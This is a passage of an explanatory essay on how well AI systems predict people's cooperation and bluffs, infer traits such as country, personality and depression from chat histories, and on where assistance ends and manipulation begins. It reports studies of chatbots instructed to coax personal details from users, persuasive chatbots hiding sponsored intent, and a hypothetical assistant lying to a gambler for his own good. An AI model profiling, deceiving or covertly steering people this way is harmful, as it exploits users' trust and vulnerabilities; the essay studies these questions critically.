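The asymmetry makes sense if defectors imitate cooperators. People who mean to keep a promise have nothing to hide, and some say so in ways that a person planning to break it would avoid if they were reluctant to lie. But when a defector imitates cooperators well, the transcript contains nothing that distinguishes the two, so the forecaster can be fairly sure about some cooperators but has to guess about everyone else.

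Another possible reason is that developers train language models to give answers that people approve of. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, examined 120 pairs of models with openly available weights. Each pair contained a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version with this further training. The researchers gave both models the history of a game that a person had played against a language model, and recorded the probability that each assigned to the person's next choice. The data covered 10,050 choices in bargaining, price negotiation, persuasion and simple repeated games.

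The base model's probabilities matched people's choices better than those of the model with further training in 213 of 235 comparisons. In the first round of the bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games, the models with further training did better. The base models did better from the second round, when players had something to repay or avenge. Instructing the models to think like a selfish player did not remove the difference. Shapira and colleagues conclude that further training makes models predict more of the behaviour that people endorse, such as fairness, and less of what people actually do, such as retaliating.

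*Can GPT Mimic Human Preferences?* found that GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, also expected people to cooperate more than they did. This bias may contribute to GPT-5's trouble with defectors. But the human forecasters failed in the same way without a language model's training, so the lack of evidence in the transcripts seems more likely to be the main cause.

### Groups and individuals

Someone can correctly forecast that 46 of the next 100 contestants will steal without knowing which ones. Their best guess about each contestant is then "split", which will be right only 54% of the time. Many recent claims that AI can predict human behaviour are about groups, so they are little evidence that it can predict whether one particular seller will keep her word.

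The group forecasts have become quite good. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) trained a neural network on more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 two-player games, and the network predicted choices better than the leading theories. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) started with a game in which two players each request an amount from 11 to 20. Each receives that amount, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other also gets a bonus. Manning and Horton instructed copies of GPT-4o to reason to different depths about the other player, and adjusted the mixture of instructions until the copies' choices matched a set of fewer than 200 human choices.

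They then used the same mixture to predict how 4,500 people would play 1,500 new games. In the average game, it assigned 1.54 times as much probability to the choices people made as GPT-4o did without the instructions, and 1.38 times as much as the standard game-theoretic solution did. These predictions are useful for designing an auction, but a bidder can't use them to learn how deeply a particular opponent is thinking.

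Group averages can also hide large differences between models. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models on 121 games that people had played at a festival in Barcelona. People cooperated 48% of the time, Llama 40%, Qwen 57% and Mistral 72%. Llama also came closest to the human pattern across games, but only after the researchers guided its reasoning step by step and filtered out illogical answers. They studied averages because simulating individual participants is much harder.

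In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a language model score people on behavioural traits from their choices, messages and survey answers in earlier experiments. Giving a simulator these scores improved its forecasts of how new groups would play under new rules. But profiles with every available trait did no better than profiles with only the most useful one, and a profile from one kind of game could worsen forecasts for another kind of game. The new groups were made up of different people, so the experiment did not test whether a profile predicts what the person it describes will do next. The paper also cites Binz and colleagues (2026), who found that demographic and questionnaire data barely improved predictions of individual responses.

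A person's own record in the same situation helps much more. *Predicting Human Cooperation* (Nay and Vorobeychik, 2016) combined 168,386 choices from 30 versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The researchers repeatedly fitted a simple statistical model to 29 versions and tested it on the remaining one. The model predicted a player's first move with 68% accuracy from the rules of the game alone. For later moves, it also used both players' previous choices and was 86% accurate, compared with 62% for a guess based on average cooperation. The best single predictor was the player's own last move.

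High accuracy of this kind is possible largely because people tend to repeat their past behavior. If a supplier delivers on time nine times and then disappears with the tenth payment, a rule that always predicts on-time delivery is right 90% of the time but misses the failure the buyer most needed to foresee. A swindler may keep small promises to build a good record. A record of kept promises is most informative when the next promise resembles the earlier ones and breaking it is no more tempting.

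### When keeping a promise pays

The rules of a game can make a promise believable no matter who makes it. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in a laboratory, most of them against GPT-5.2. If both players cooperated, each earned 30 points, and if both defected, each earned 17. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other earned nothing. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, so a match lasted five rounds on average.

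A player who keeps cooperating with a willing partner can expect 5 × 30 = 150 points. A player who defects immediately, and whose partner then defects for the rest of the match, can expect 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. A selfish player therefore has a reason to keep a promise to cooperate, unlike a selfish contestant on *Golden Balls*.

Without chat, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds. One conversation before each match raised this to 84%, and a conversation before every round raised it to 85%. The messages were not binding, but they helped both sides settle on a plan that suited them. People cooperated about eight percentage points less with another person than with the AI, although the difference was no longer statistically significant in the last three matches. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that one conversation per match was enough because GPT-5.2 was predictable. It nearly always cooperated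 in the first round and rarely defected first.

The experiment's results are encouraging for cooperation between people and machines, but neither side had much reason to lie. Our car seller's situation is closer to *Golden Balls*, because she will probably never meet the buyer again and her claim that the price is final doesn't describe a plan that benefits both of them.

### Threats, bluffs and resolve

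Carrying out a threat often hurts the person who made it. Suppose a seller who would secretly accept $8,200 threatens to walk away from an offer of $8,600. If the buyer doesn't raise the offer, walking away costs her $400 unless another buyer turns up. It gains her only a reputation for meaning what she says, which is worth little in a single sale.

Anwar and Georgalos report that players honoured promises to cooperate in 94–98% of cases but carried out threats to punish in only 50%. The paper presents this as a finding about human participants, but the calculation pools messages from people and GPT-5.2. The 50% comes from the version with chat before every round. In that version, by the paper's counts, players made threats in about 560 chat turns, and only about 14 of those turns were by humans. The figure therefore mainly reflects how often GPT-5.2 carried out its own threats. Conditional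 promises by humans, such as "I'll cooperate as long as you do", were similarly rare.

People rarely made threats in this experiment. They did so in 1.6% of their turns when they could talk to the AI before every round, and in none of the 932 turns when they talked to another person. The experiment therefore provides almost no data on whether people carry out their threats.

Successful cooperation also hides how people would respond to betrayal. A player who would forgive anything and a player who would retaliate forever behave identically until someone defects. In the two versions with chat between people and AI, only about 16% of rounds came after a defection and could help tell such players apart. A buyer's agent with a year of friendly messages to learn from has the same problem, because the seller's resolve may never have been tested.

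The closest evidence on resolve comes from Shapira and colleagues, whose data include 1,788 human decisions about how to divide a sum of money and 1,182 about the price of an item. In the division game, the money lost value with each round of delay, so holding out had a cost. The models could predict to some extent whether people would accept a particular offer, which is a different task from finding the worst price a person would accept.

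An agent could try to estimate the lowest price a seller would accept from predictions of how she would respond to different offers. If a model predicts a 20% chance that she accepts $8,400, 50% for $8,600 and 80% for $8,800, then $8,600 is a reasonable estimate of what she would take now. But she may refuse an offer above her limit because she hopes for a better one, so this estimate may be higher than her limit.

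Shapira and colleagues' negotiation data would allow a direct test, because the researchers assigned each person a value for the item and therefore know the worst price that person should accept. They could ask a model to estimate this value after each message and compare the estimate with the assigned value, as Zhang and colleagues did with simulated counterparts. Real people might reveal more or less than the simulated counterparts did. A test of bluffing would also need people who could choose to lie about their limits, with money at stake.

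We should be even more careful about applying these results to a government's willingness to fight. That depends on domestic politics, alliances and what its leaders believe about the enemy, none of which is present in a game over a few dollars. There are also few serious crises to learn from, and when one ends in a concession, we can't tell whether the threatened war would have happened.

### When people know that a machine is judging them

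The *Golden Balls* contestants did not know that software would later analyse their faces. A contestant who had seen the table of features could stop looking left and make an explicit promise. If enough people who planned to steal did this, an explicit promise would become as uninformative as the general claim that everyone already makes. Contestants could not change their age or the size of the prize, so the algorithm's predictions would increasingly depend on facts that have nothing to do with a person's honesty. A young contestant who intended to split would look suspicious because other young contestants had stolen.

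Language models make it easier to imitate an honest person's wording, as when Llama 3.3 rewrote false stories that then passed a lie detector. In *Trust in times of AI*, Bogliacino, Buonanno and colleagues (2023) studied AI-assisted messages in a trust game, in which one player hands over money and relies on the other to return a fair share. According to Anwar and Georgalos's summary, the AI-generated messages contained more promises, but people believed each promise less, and overall trust stayed about the same. We would expect people to respond roughly this way when promises become easier to produce.

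Base rates can also change when people act on predictions. Suppose an agent that advises buyers learns from past sales that 30% of final offers are bluffs. Refusing the $9,000 offer is worthwhile only if the chance of a bluff is above 56%, so the agent tells its users to accept. Sellers then find that final offers work, and more of them start to bluff. The 30% estimate was correct when the agent made it, but it becomes too low because buyers acted on it.

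Suppose a *Golden Balls* contestant could try to prove their honesty by asking the algorithm for a verdict in front of the other player. With the error rates estimated above, a verdict of "split" would raise the contestant's apparent chance of splitting from 54% to 70%, and a verdict of "steal" would lower it to 38%. An honest contestant would have about a 36% chance of getting the wrong verdict, so on average the test would raise their apparent chance of splitting only to about 58%. Many honest people might reasonably decline such a test, so the other player shouldn't treat a refusal as an admission that the contestant plans to steal.

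Even a perfect verdict would not always help honest contestants, because a partner who is certain that the contestant will split can win the whole prize by stealing. The verdict would protect them only if their partners wanted to cooperate and were holding back out of fear. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy note that some people do prefer to cooperate if they expect the other person to.

The car seller could use Schelling's method to make her final offer believable without anyone having to judge her sincerity. She might have her software agent handle the sale, with a minimum price of $9,000 that she can't change until Saturday, and let the buyer's agent inspect that setting. The buyer's agent would also have to check that she couldn't sell the car herself for less.

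## Inferring personal traits and vulnerabilities

The buyer's agent could look for something that would make the seller give way, such as anxiety, loneliness or a shortage of money, instead of judging whether her offer is final. Language models can infer some facts about people from ordinary writing quite well, including which country they live in. They are much worse at inferring personality, and how well they detect depression depends heavily on what people were talking about.

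### How a system builds a profile

People often tell chatbots about themselves directly. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) examined ChatGPT histories donated by people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Llama 3.3, a 2024 model, classified 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages as containing personal information. About a quarter of those messages concerned work or education, 12% concerned mood or personality, and 6% concerned money. Only 1.5% stated the person's age. Most of the information came up while people were asking for help with something else. For example, the car seller might reveal that her rent is late by asking a chatbot to draft a letter to her landlord about it.

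A system can also use details that a person mentions to infer other facts that tend to go with them. For example, someone who complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn" probably lives in Melbourne, where drivers often have to make this manoeuvre. Most clues are weaker, but an algorithm can combine hundreds of them, and a chatbot can also ask for missing information.

Some chatbots save information about their users. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from the same four countries, along with the notes that ChatGPT's memory feature had saved about the users. More than 95% of the notes followed a message in which the user had not asked ChatGPT to remember anything. The notes also tended to record passing symptoms as lasting traits, so ChatGPT might save a permanent note about insomnia after a user mentions a week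 of bad sleep. Llama 3.3 classified 21% of the conversations as containing health data, but that category includes talk of diet and exercise.

### From Facebook likes to Reddit comments

The best-known early result came from Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*. Their 86,220 volunteers completed a 100-question personality test. Computer predictions based on the pages volunteers had "liked" on Facebook had a correlation of 0.56 with the test results, compared with 0.49 for judgments by their Facebook friends. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, only a spouse came close to the computer's accuracy.

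A correlation of 0.56 still leaves a lot of room for error about any one person. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chance that a prediction puts someone on the correct side of the average is:

½ + arcsin(*r*) / π

where *r* is the correlation. This gives 69% for the computer and 66% for the friends, compared with 50% for guessing.

Language models made it possible to profile people without first training an algorithm on thousands of test results. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes, including location, income, age and relationship status. The models' first guess was right up to about 85% of the time, and their top three guesses included the right answer about 95% of the time. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human profilers.

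The 85% figure covers only attributes that the researchers could label by reading users' comments, since they had no information from the users themselves. They labelled 1,184 of a possible 4,160 attributes, including income for 53 people, and they had chosen forums where personal details were likely to appear. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how many facts a model could work out about a random Reddit user. The experiment shows that models can match careful human readers on clues that those readers noticed, at a price that makes profiling millions of people practical.

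### What chat histories reveal

Zaman and Garimella could check accuracy better because their 1,057 participants reported their own age, gender and country. The researchers removed messages in which people had identified themselves and asked Llama 3.3 to infer these facts from the rest. The table gives Llama's overall accuracy, calculated from the results for each group.

| Attribute | Llama 3.3 | Always giving the most common answer |
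|---|---|---|
| Country | 81% | 43% |
| Gender | 76% | 66% |
| Age bracket (four options) | 52% | 40% |

When the model settled on the correct gender or country, the first 5% of the person's history was usually enough. For a subgroup of 212 Indian participants, the model also inferred monthly income, with an F1 score of 0.56 out of 1. With Google searches, the score for income was slightly higher, at 0.62.

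Income is also a poor stand-in for financial stress. A well-paid person may be unable to pay this week's rent, while someone on a low income may have no debts or urgent bills. An AI agent looking for a desperate seller would learn more from a seller's letter to her landlord about the rent than from a correct guess about her salary.

Many of the model's mistakes came from stereotypes. Zaman and Garimella read its explanations and found that it treated technical subjects as a sign of being male, fluent English as a sign of being American, and an interest in current technology as a sign of youth. It identified only half of the women and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. It missed almost half of the Pakistani participants, often placing them in the United States or Britain.

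A stereotype can still raise the average score. Two-thirds of the participants were men, so a model that guesses "male" too often will score higher than its ability to infer gender warrants. Its errors will fall mostly on people who don't fit the stereotype, such as female engineers, and a longer history may only give the model more technical questions to mistake for signs that the user is a man.

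Personality is harder to infer than country or gender. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people. They trained a small language model, RoBERTa, to sort people into three levels on each of the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. It beat random guessing in several but not all cases. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, gives a top accuracy of 61% and reports that longer histories helped.

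Conversations about relationships and personal reflection revealed the most about extraversion, with accuracy 44% above the baseline in relative terms. If the baseline were one in three, the model would have been right about 48% of the time.

Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, got weaker results from models with no special training. GPT-4.1 Mini, a Llama model and a DeepSeek model read interviews in which 518 people described recent emotional and social experiences. Across the five traits, the highest correlation between a model's ratings and people's own scores was 0.25, enough to put someone on the correct side of the average about 58% of the time. GPT-4.1 Mini achieved this on conscientiousness, the trait that the ETH Zurich model of Cögendez and colleagues inferred least accurately, so it is hard to generalize about which traits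 models infer well.

All of these models were small or outdated by late 2026, and a frontier model given a year of someone's chats might do better. The 2015 Facebook correlation is still much higher than the interview result, probably because the Facebook algorithm was trained on thousands of people's test scores.

### Depression and loneliness

In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 766 people with their answers to an eight-question depression survey. About a quarter scored at or above the threshold for moderate symptoms. They used ChatGPT more at night, said "I" more often and asked for support in 11% of conversations, against 5% for everyone else. (The figures for support come from a sample weighted towards health conversations.)

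These differences were too small to identify individuals. The best predictor, which counted types of words, had an AUC of 0.591. It flagged 49% of the people with moderate or worse symptoms. Of everyone it flagged, 34% had symptoms that severe, compared with about 25% of the whole group.

Tieleman, Bell and colleagues at Slingshot AI, which makes the mental-health chatbot Ash, trained Qwen 3.5 on users' first week of conversations with Ash. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026), they report an AUC of 0.88 on a very similar questionnaire. Part of the improvement may come from using a language model instead of word counts. Part may also come from what people talk about, since they tell Ash about their mood and sleep, while many ChatGPT conversations are about emails or code. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine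 Learning*, a meta-analysis, found a similar effect of context, with 84% accuracy for structured clinical interviews and 70% for free-form talk between patients and therapists.

Ash's users are also unusually likely to be depressed. About 80% of those in the test were above the threshold, as were 91% of the people the model flagged. The model caught 92% of depressed users but also flagged 36% of the others. If a quarter of users were depressed, the same error rates would mean that only 46% of flags were correct. If one in twenty were depressed, only 12% would be. The model would probably do worse with people who don't talk about their feelings. Even on Ash, it put only one of the 29 users with minimal symptoms in the correct category and rated the other 28 as more depressed than they were.

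There is less evidence about loneliness. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, GPT-4o mini labelled 2.2% of conversations from the group with higher depression scores as being about loneliness or isolation, compared with 0.8% for the others. But the survey asked about depression rather than loneliness, and nobody validated the labels, so the study doesn't show that a model can tell who is lonely.

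### Chatbots that ask for personal information

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested what happens when a chatbot tries to learn about its user. They randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three open models from Meta and Mistral with four ways of behaving:

- The ordinary chatbot had no instruction to collect information.
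- The direct one openly asked for personal details.
- The "user-benefit" one helped with the person's request before asking.
- The "reciprocal" one also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

Participants thought the study was about their experience of using a chatbot, and learned its full purpose afterwards. Most people revealed almost nothing to the ordinary chatbot. The direct and user-benefit versions collected the most personal information, with no significant difference between them. The reciprocal version collected less than either, but far more than the ordinary one. King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) reports an increase of up to 12.5 times. The ratio is so large partly because the ordinary chatbot rarely asked for anything.

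King's College London also calls the reciprocal strategy the most effective, but this is true only if the quality of the information matters more than the quantity. People found the reciprocal chatbot about as trustworthy as the ordinary one and seldom lied to it. The researchers confirmed that 40 participants had given false details, either by checking recruitment records or by spotting obvious inventions. Of these, 33 had talked to the direct or user-benefit version and four to the reciprocal one. Asking directly may therefore collect more personal details, but more of them may be false.

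Over 90% of people who talked to the three data-gathering versions of the chatbot revealed some personal information, compared with 24% when Zhan and colleagues offered a voluntary form before the chat. The comparison somewhat favours the chatbots, because participants were paid to have a conversation and could easily skip the form. People most often gave their age, hobbies and country. They mentioned health and income less often, so the experiment is stronger evidence that chatbots can collect ordinary facts than that they can uncover vulnerabilities.

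### What counts as the right answer

Most of these studies compare a model's guess with what people say about themselves. This is reasonable for age, but people can misjudge their own personality or mood, or click through a questionnaire without reading it. When Tieleman and colleagues had a language model compare questionnaires with conversations, the model found a clear contradiction in 10% of all cases and in a third of those where the questionnaire showed minimal symptoms.

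*Deep learning for detecting depression in individuals with and without alexithymia* used clinicians' ratings as the standard, rather than people's own answers. Language models analysing what people said detected depression with AUCs of 0.83 to 0.89, compared with 0.79 for a self-report scale. Among people with alexithymia, who have difficulty recognising and describing their own feelings, the scale's AUC fell to 0.35, worse than guessing. A model that correctly assessed depression in this group would look inaccurate if researchers compared it only with the group's own answers.

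A model's judgments can be consistent but wrong. Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini three times on the same interviews, and its conscientiousness scores agreed perfectly. Yet no model's conscientiousness scores had a correlation above 0.25 with people's own scores. Judgments about passing states may not even be consistent. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) had GPT-4o and two Gemini models repeatedly assess callers' states in call-centre conversations. Only 31 of 213 measures met the study's reliability criteria. Some of the others were stable when averaged over many calls, which might help a manager compare procedures but wouldn't help an agent judge how the current caller feels.

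A model can also learn misleading cues from its training data. Burdisso and colleagues (2024) found that many systems for detecting depression in interviews relied on the interviewer's scripted questions instead of the participant's answers. A model's accuracy for one group may also be a poor guide to its accuracy for another. Rai and colleagues (2024) trained a model on White people's Facebook posts, and its predictions correlated with depression scores at 0.39 among White participants but only 0.13 among Black participants.

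### From a trait to influence

Suppose the buyer's agent decides that the car seller is afraid of conflict and sends her a curt message to make her drop the price. This works only if the agent is right about her fear, people who fear conflict give in to curt messages more readily than others do, and the agent's message exploits that difference. Warnings about AI profiling often treat evidence for the first condition as evidence for all three.

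There is strong evidence that models can infer a person's country, moderate evidence that they can infer gender, and weak evidence that they can infer personality. The evidence that they can infer depression is good for one mental-health app but poor for general ChatGPT use.

There is much less evidence here that these traits make people easier to influence. Researchers have proposed, for example, that agreeable people are more susceptible to phishing, but the studies of chat histories measured people's traits, not how they responded to pressure. If a trait only weakly predicts who gives in to pressure, a model's errors in guessing the trait make the prediction weaker still. Suppose the model's guess has a correlation of 0.25 with the real trait, and the trait has a correlation of 0.3 with giving in. If the guess is informative only through the trait, its correlation with giving in is only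 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. The model would then be right about whether someone is easier or harder to sway than average about 52% of the time.

That is of little use against one seller, but it might be enough for a scammer with a million targets, who loses almost nothing by being wrong about most of them. According to Desmarais, the ETH Zurich researchers similarly described the risks of personality inference as small for individuals but major at a large scale.

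An agent can also influence someone without inferring their personality traits. If a seller says her rent is due on Friday, the agent has a specific reason to think an offer of cash on Thursday will tempt her. Or it could try different messages on many sellers and learn which messages work. Experiments comparing tailored with untailored messages test whether the whole process works, but if it doesn't, they can't show which step failed.

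*Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) tested how well AI systems adapt their conversation to a user's personality, using two language models to rate them from 1 to 5. Telling a system the user's trait raised its score by 1.18 points on average. When the system had to infer the trait from the conversation, the gain was about 40% as large. Systems adapted well to extraverts but hardly at all to introverted or emotionally stable users, even when told the user's trait. The ratings measured how well the replies suited the user, not whether they changed what the user did.

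In ordinary use, ChatGPT did not seem to exploit signs of depression. Sehgal and colleagues found that it agreed uncritically with more depressed users slightly more often, but the difference did not hold up after they accounted for the topic, the model and other factors. It was also no more likely to suggest professional help to them (17% of health conversations, against 16% for less depressed users). These are averages for a product that presumably had no instruction to exploit anyone, and an agent told to get the lowest price for a car might behave differently.

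## What separates assistance from manipulation

Suppose a chatbot infers from a conversation that a man is in despair. It can give him the number of a crisis line, or it can help an advertiser sell him something while he is low. The second possibility predates today's chatbots. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) recounts a 2017 newspaper report that a leaked Facebook document described how advertisers could reach teenagers when they felt "stressed" or "useless". Facebook called the report misleading and denied that the document's analysis was for targeting advertisements.

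An estimate of someone's price limit can also help or hurt them. Say the car seller would accept $8,200 and the buyer would pay up to $10,000. The seller's agent needs her limit so that it doesn't reject an offer she would accept. If the buyer's agent infers that limit, it can offer $8,250 and leave her only $50 of the $1,800 between the two limits.

That would cost the seller money, but it needn't involve manipulation. The buyer's agent could make a plain offer that she is free to refuse, without lying to or frightening her. Whether an agent is manipulating someone depends on how it uses what it has inferred.

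### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. One common idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), is that manipulation bypasses reason. A subliminal message that made people buy a drink without thinking would be the purest example, if such messages worked as well as people imagine. A strict version of this account leaves out most everyday manipulation, since someone who gives in to a guilt trip, for example, has usually thought about it. A loose version, which counts every non-rational influence as manipulation, would include dressing up for a job interview. Some philosophers therefore say that manipulation makes a person's reasoning worse without bypassing it.

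Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. Suppose someone who loves martinis is trying not to drink, and some friends secretly arrange for them to come across articles about alcohol and weight gain. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation, even though the person agrees that they shouldn't drink. Under their definition, other friends who parade martinis in front of the person aren't manipulating them, because the person can see the temptation and decide how to respond.

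People usually notice nagging and guilt trips, yet most of us would call them manipulative, which counts against the view that manipulation must be hidden. Susser and colleagues reply that an influence someone notices is either irresistible, which makes it coercion, or resistible, in which case the person has simply acted on bad reasons. This division seems too simple, because a lonely person may see exactly what a companion chatbot is doing when it begs them not to log off and still find it hard to leave.

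In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Noggle proposes that a manipulator tries to give someone a faulty mental state: a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or attention to something that matters less to the decision. In 2025, Noggle extended the account to pressure, arguing that nagging works when people give in against their better judgment.

The three accounts disagree about some hard cases:

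| Case | Does it bypass reason? | Is it hidden? | Does it create a faulty mental state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true but frightening health warning | Only if every appeal to emotion counts | No | Only if the fear exceeds the danger |
| Flattery that works even when noticed | Partly, if liking the flatterer replaces reasons | No | Perhaps, if the person gives in against their better judgment |
| A nudge the person would welcome | Often, if it works through habit or bias | Sometimes | Not if it draws attention to something important |

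Graphic warnings on cigarette packets are not hidden influence, because smokers can easily work out why they are there. Susser and colleagues say identical warnings would be hidden influence if the alcohol industry had secretly bribed officials to introduce them so that people would drink instead of smoking.

Nudges are harder to judge. Patients may be more likely to choose an operation with a "90% survival rate" than one with a "10% fatality rate", though the two mean the same thing. A surgeon has to mention one of them first, but that doesn't justify choosing the order to get the answer the surgeon prefers. A patient might be happy with the decision and still object to how the surgeon influenced it.

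Some philosophers conclude that manipulation has no exact definition and comes in degrees. In a 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen lists features that make an influence more manipulative, such as exploiting a vulnerability or having effects the person doesn't want. A list like this is less tidy than a definition but fits the hard cases better.

Software raises a further problem because it may have no intentions. An algorithm that tries thousands of messages and keeps whichever sells best may frighten people, though nobody chose to frighten them. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as requiring an intention to hide the influence, so they would have trouble applying the term here. Michael Klenk argues that someone manipulates when they don't care whether their influence shows people good reasons to act. This definition seems to fit software better, since an auditor can check whether the developers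 rewarded the algorithm only for sales.

### Harm in the process and in the outcome

Google DeepMind uses a similar distinction when it tests its models. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes rational persuasion as influence through facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence that a person can examine. It defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

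They also distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm comes from interfering with a person's reasoning, and they say it occurs whenever someone is manipulated. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation changes what the person believes or does in a way that is against their interest. If the buyer's agent falsely tells the seller that her model of car faces a recall, and she checks and ignores the claim, she suffers process harm but not outcome harm.

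DeepMind's *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) illustrates the difference with one AI model that provides facts to support a good healthcare decision and another that uses fear to push someone into a bad one. These examples differ in both method and result, so they leave out harder cases, such as an AI that might frighten a man into seeing a doctor just in time, or one that might use accurate facts to talk him into an investment he can't afford. Akbulut and colleagues leave open when rational persuasion can cause harm.

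Before releasing a model, developers can check for process harm by counting the manipulative tactics in its messages. Outcome harm is harder to measure, partly because researchers can't ethically cause serious harm to test whether a model is capable of it. The distinction also matters legally because the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

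### Questions about a particular system

The theories suggest some practical questions to ask about any system that infers things about people:

- Whose goal does the influence serve?
- Does the person know what the system has inferred about them?
- Would the influence still work if they knew about it and its purpose?
- Can they correct the inference or refuse the influence?
- Would they endorse the influence later, once they knew how it worked?

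Suppose the buyer's agent learns that the seller's rent is due on Friday and offers her cash on Thursday. The offer serves the buyer, and the seller doesn't know what prompted it. But it would probably still appeal to her if she knew, she can refuse it, and she may be glad of it afterwards. If the agent invents another car and says the buyer will take it on Thursday unless she agrees, the influence depends on her not knowing the truth.

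In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether disclosure reduces a chatbot's influence. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot running GPT-5.6 Terra about a policy it was promoting. It had instructions to use facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade them. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no notice, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them little new information.

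A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. The experiment doesn't show that the half of the effect that remained was rational persuasion and the half that disappeared was manipulation. People who know that someone wants to persuade them may reject good arguments along with bad ones, and they may keep believing a false claim after a warning.

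Influence can also survive disclosure because people can't easily resist it. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings on political advertisements matched to people's personalities. The warnings did not remove the persuasive advantage of matching. Surviving disclosure is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that an influence is legitimate.

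### What shoppers did when they learned the truth

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested both disclosure and later endorsement. In the experiment, 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book to receive afterward. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a random choice would be sponsored about 20% of the time. The chatbots ran on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

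| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot that hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

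The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. This may be because people were told only that the chatbot would promote certain books, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people the instructions themselves. People may also care less about being steered towards a novel than towards a political opinion.

Participants could then keep their book or take $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, depending on the group. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, participants chose again. In the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds. This figure includes people who had chosen an unsponsored book, so it may understate regret among those who had followed the chatbot's advice.

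Salvi and colleagues conclude that people largely stood by their choices. That is true of those who kept the book, but most participants in every group had preferred a dollar to begin with. The influence can also produce the later endorsement. For example, a chatbot that convinces someone they love historical novels has changed the taste they will use to judge its advice.

### When the questions give different answers

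Paternalism, or influencing people for their own good, often passes some of the five questions and fails others. For example, a man might tell his AI assistant that he wants to stop gambling. When it later infers from his messages that he is about to place a bet, it falsely tells him that the betting site is down. The lie serves his goal, and he may be grateful for it later. But it works only because he doesn't know what the assistant is doing, which also means he can't refuse it.

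By DeepMind's definitions, the assistant caused process harm but produced a good outcome. Many philosophers would say that the lie is somewhat wrong even if its benefit outweighs the wrong, which would explain why an honest way of stopping him would have been better. Massimo Renzo adds that a paternalist who helps someone reach their own goal still denies them the freedom to decide whether to pursue it. Sarah Buss, by contrast, argues that manipulation usually leaves people able to choose, and that much of it is harmless or even valuable, as in romance.

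The assistant usually has an honest alternative. The man could ask it in advance to block betting sites at night, with a delay before he can undo the block. It could then act on the same inference with his agreement. We should be wary of letting a system lie whenever it predicts that the person will be grateful, because it would be relying on its own guess when the person can't correct that guess.

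The questions can also have conflicting answers when nobody is being paternalistic. A low offer based on the seller's secret limit serves the buyer's goal rather than hers, and she would probably resent it if she knew, but it doesn't interfere with her reasoning. We might call the offer unfair or an invasion of privacy, but calling it manipulation would blur the difference between hard bargaining and trickery.

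### Measured benefits and their errors

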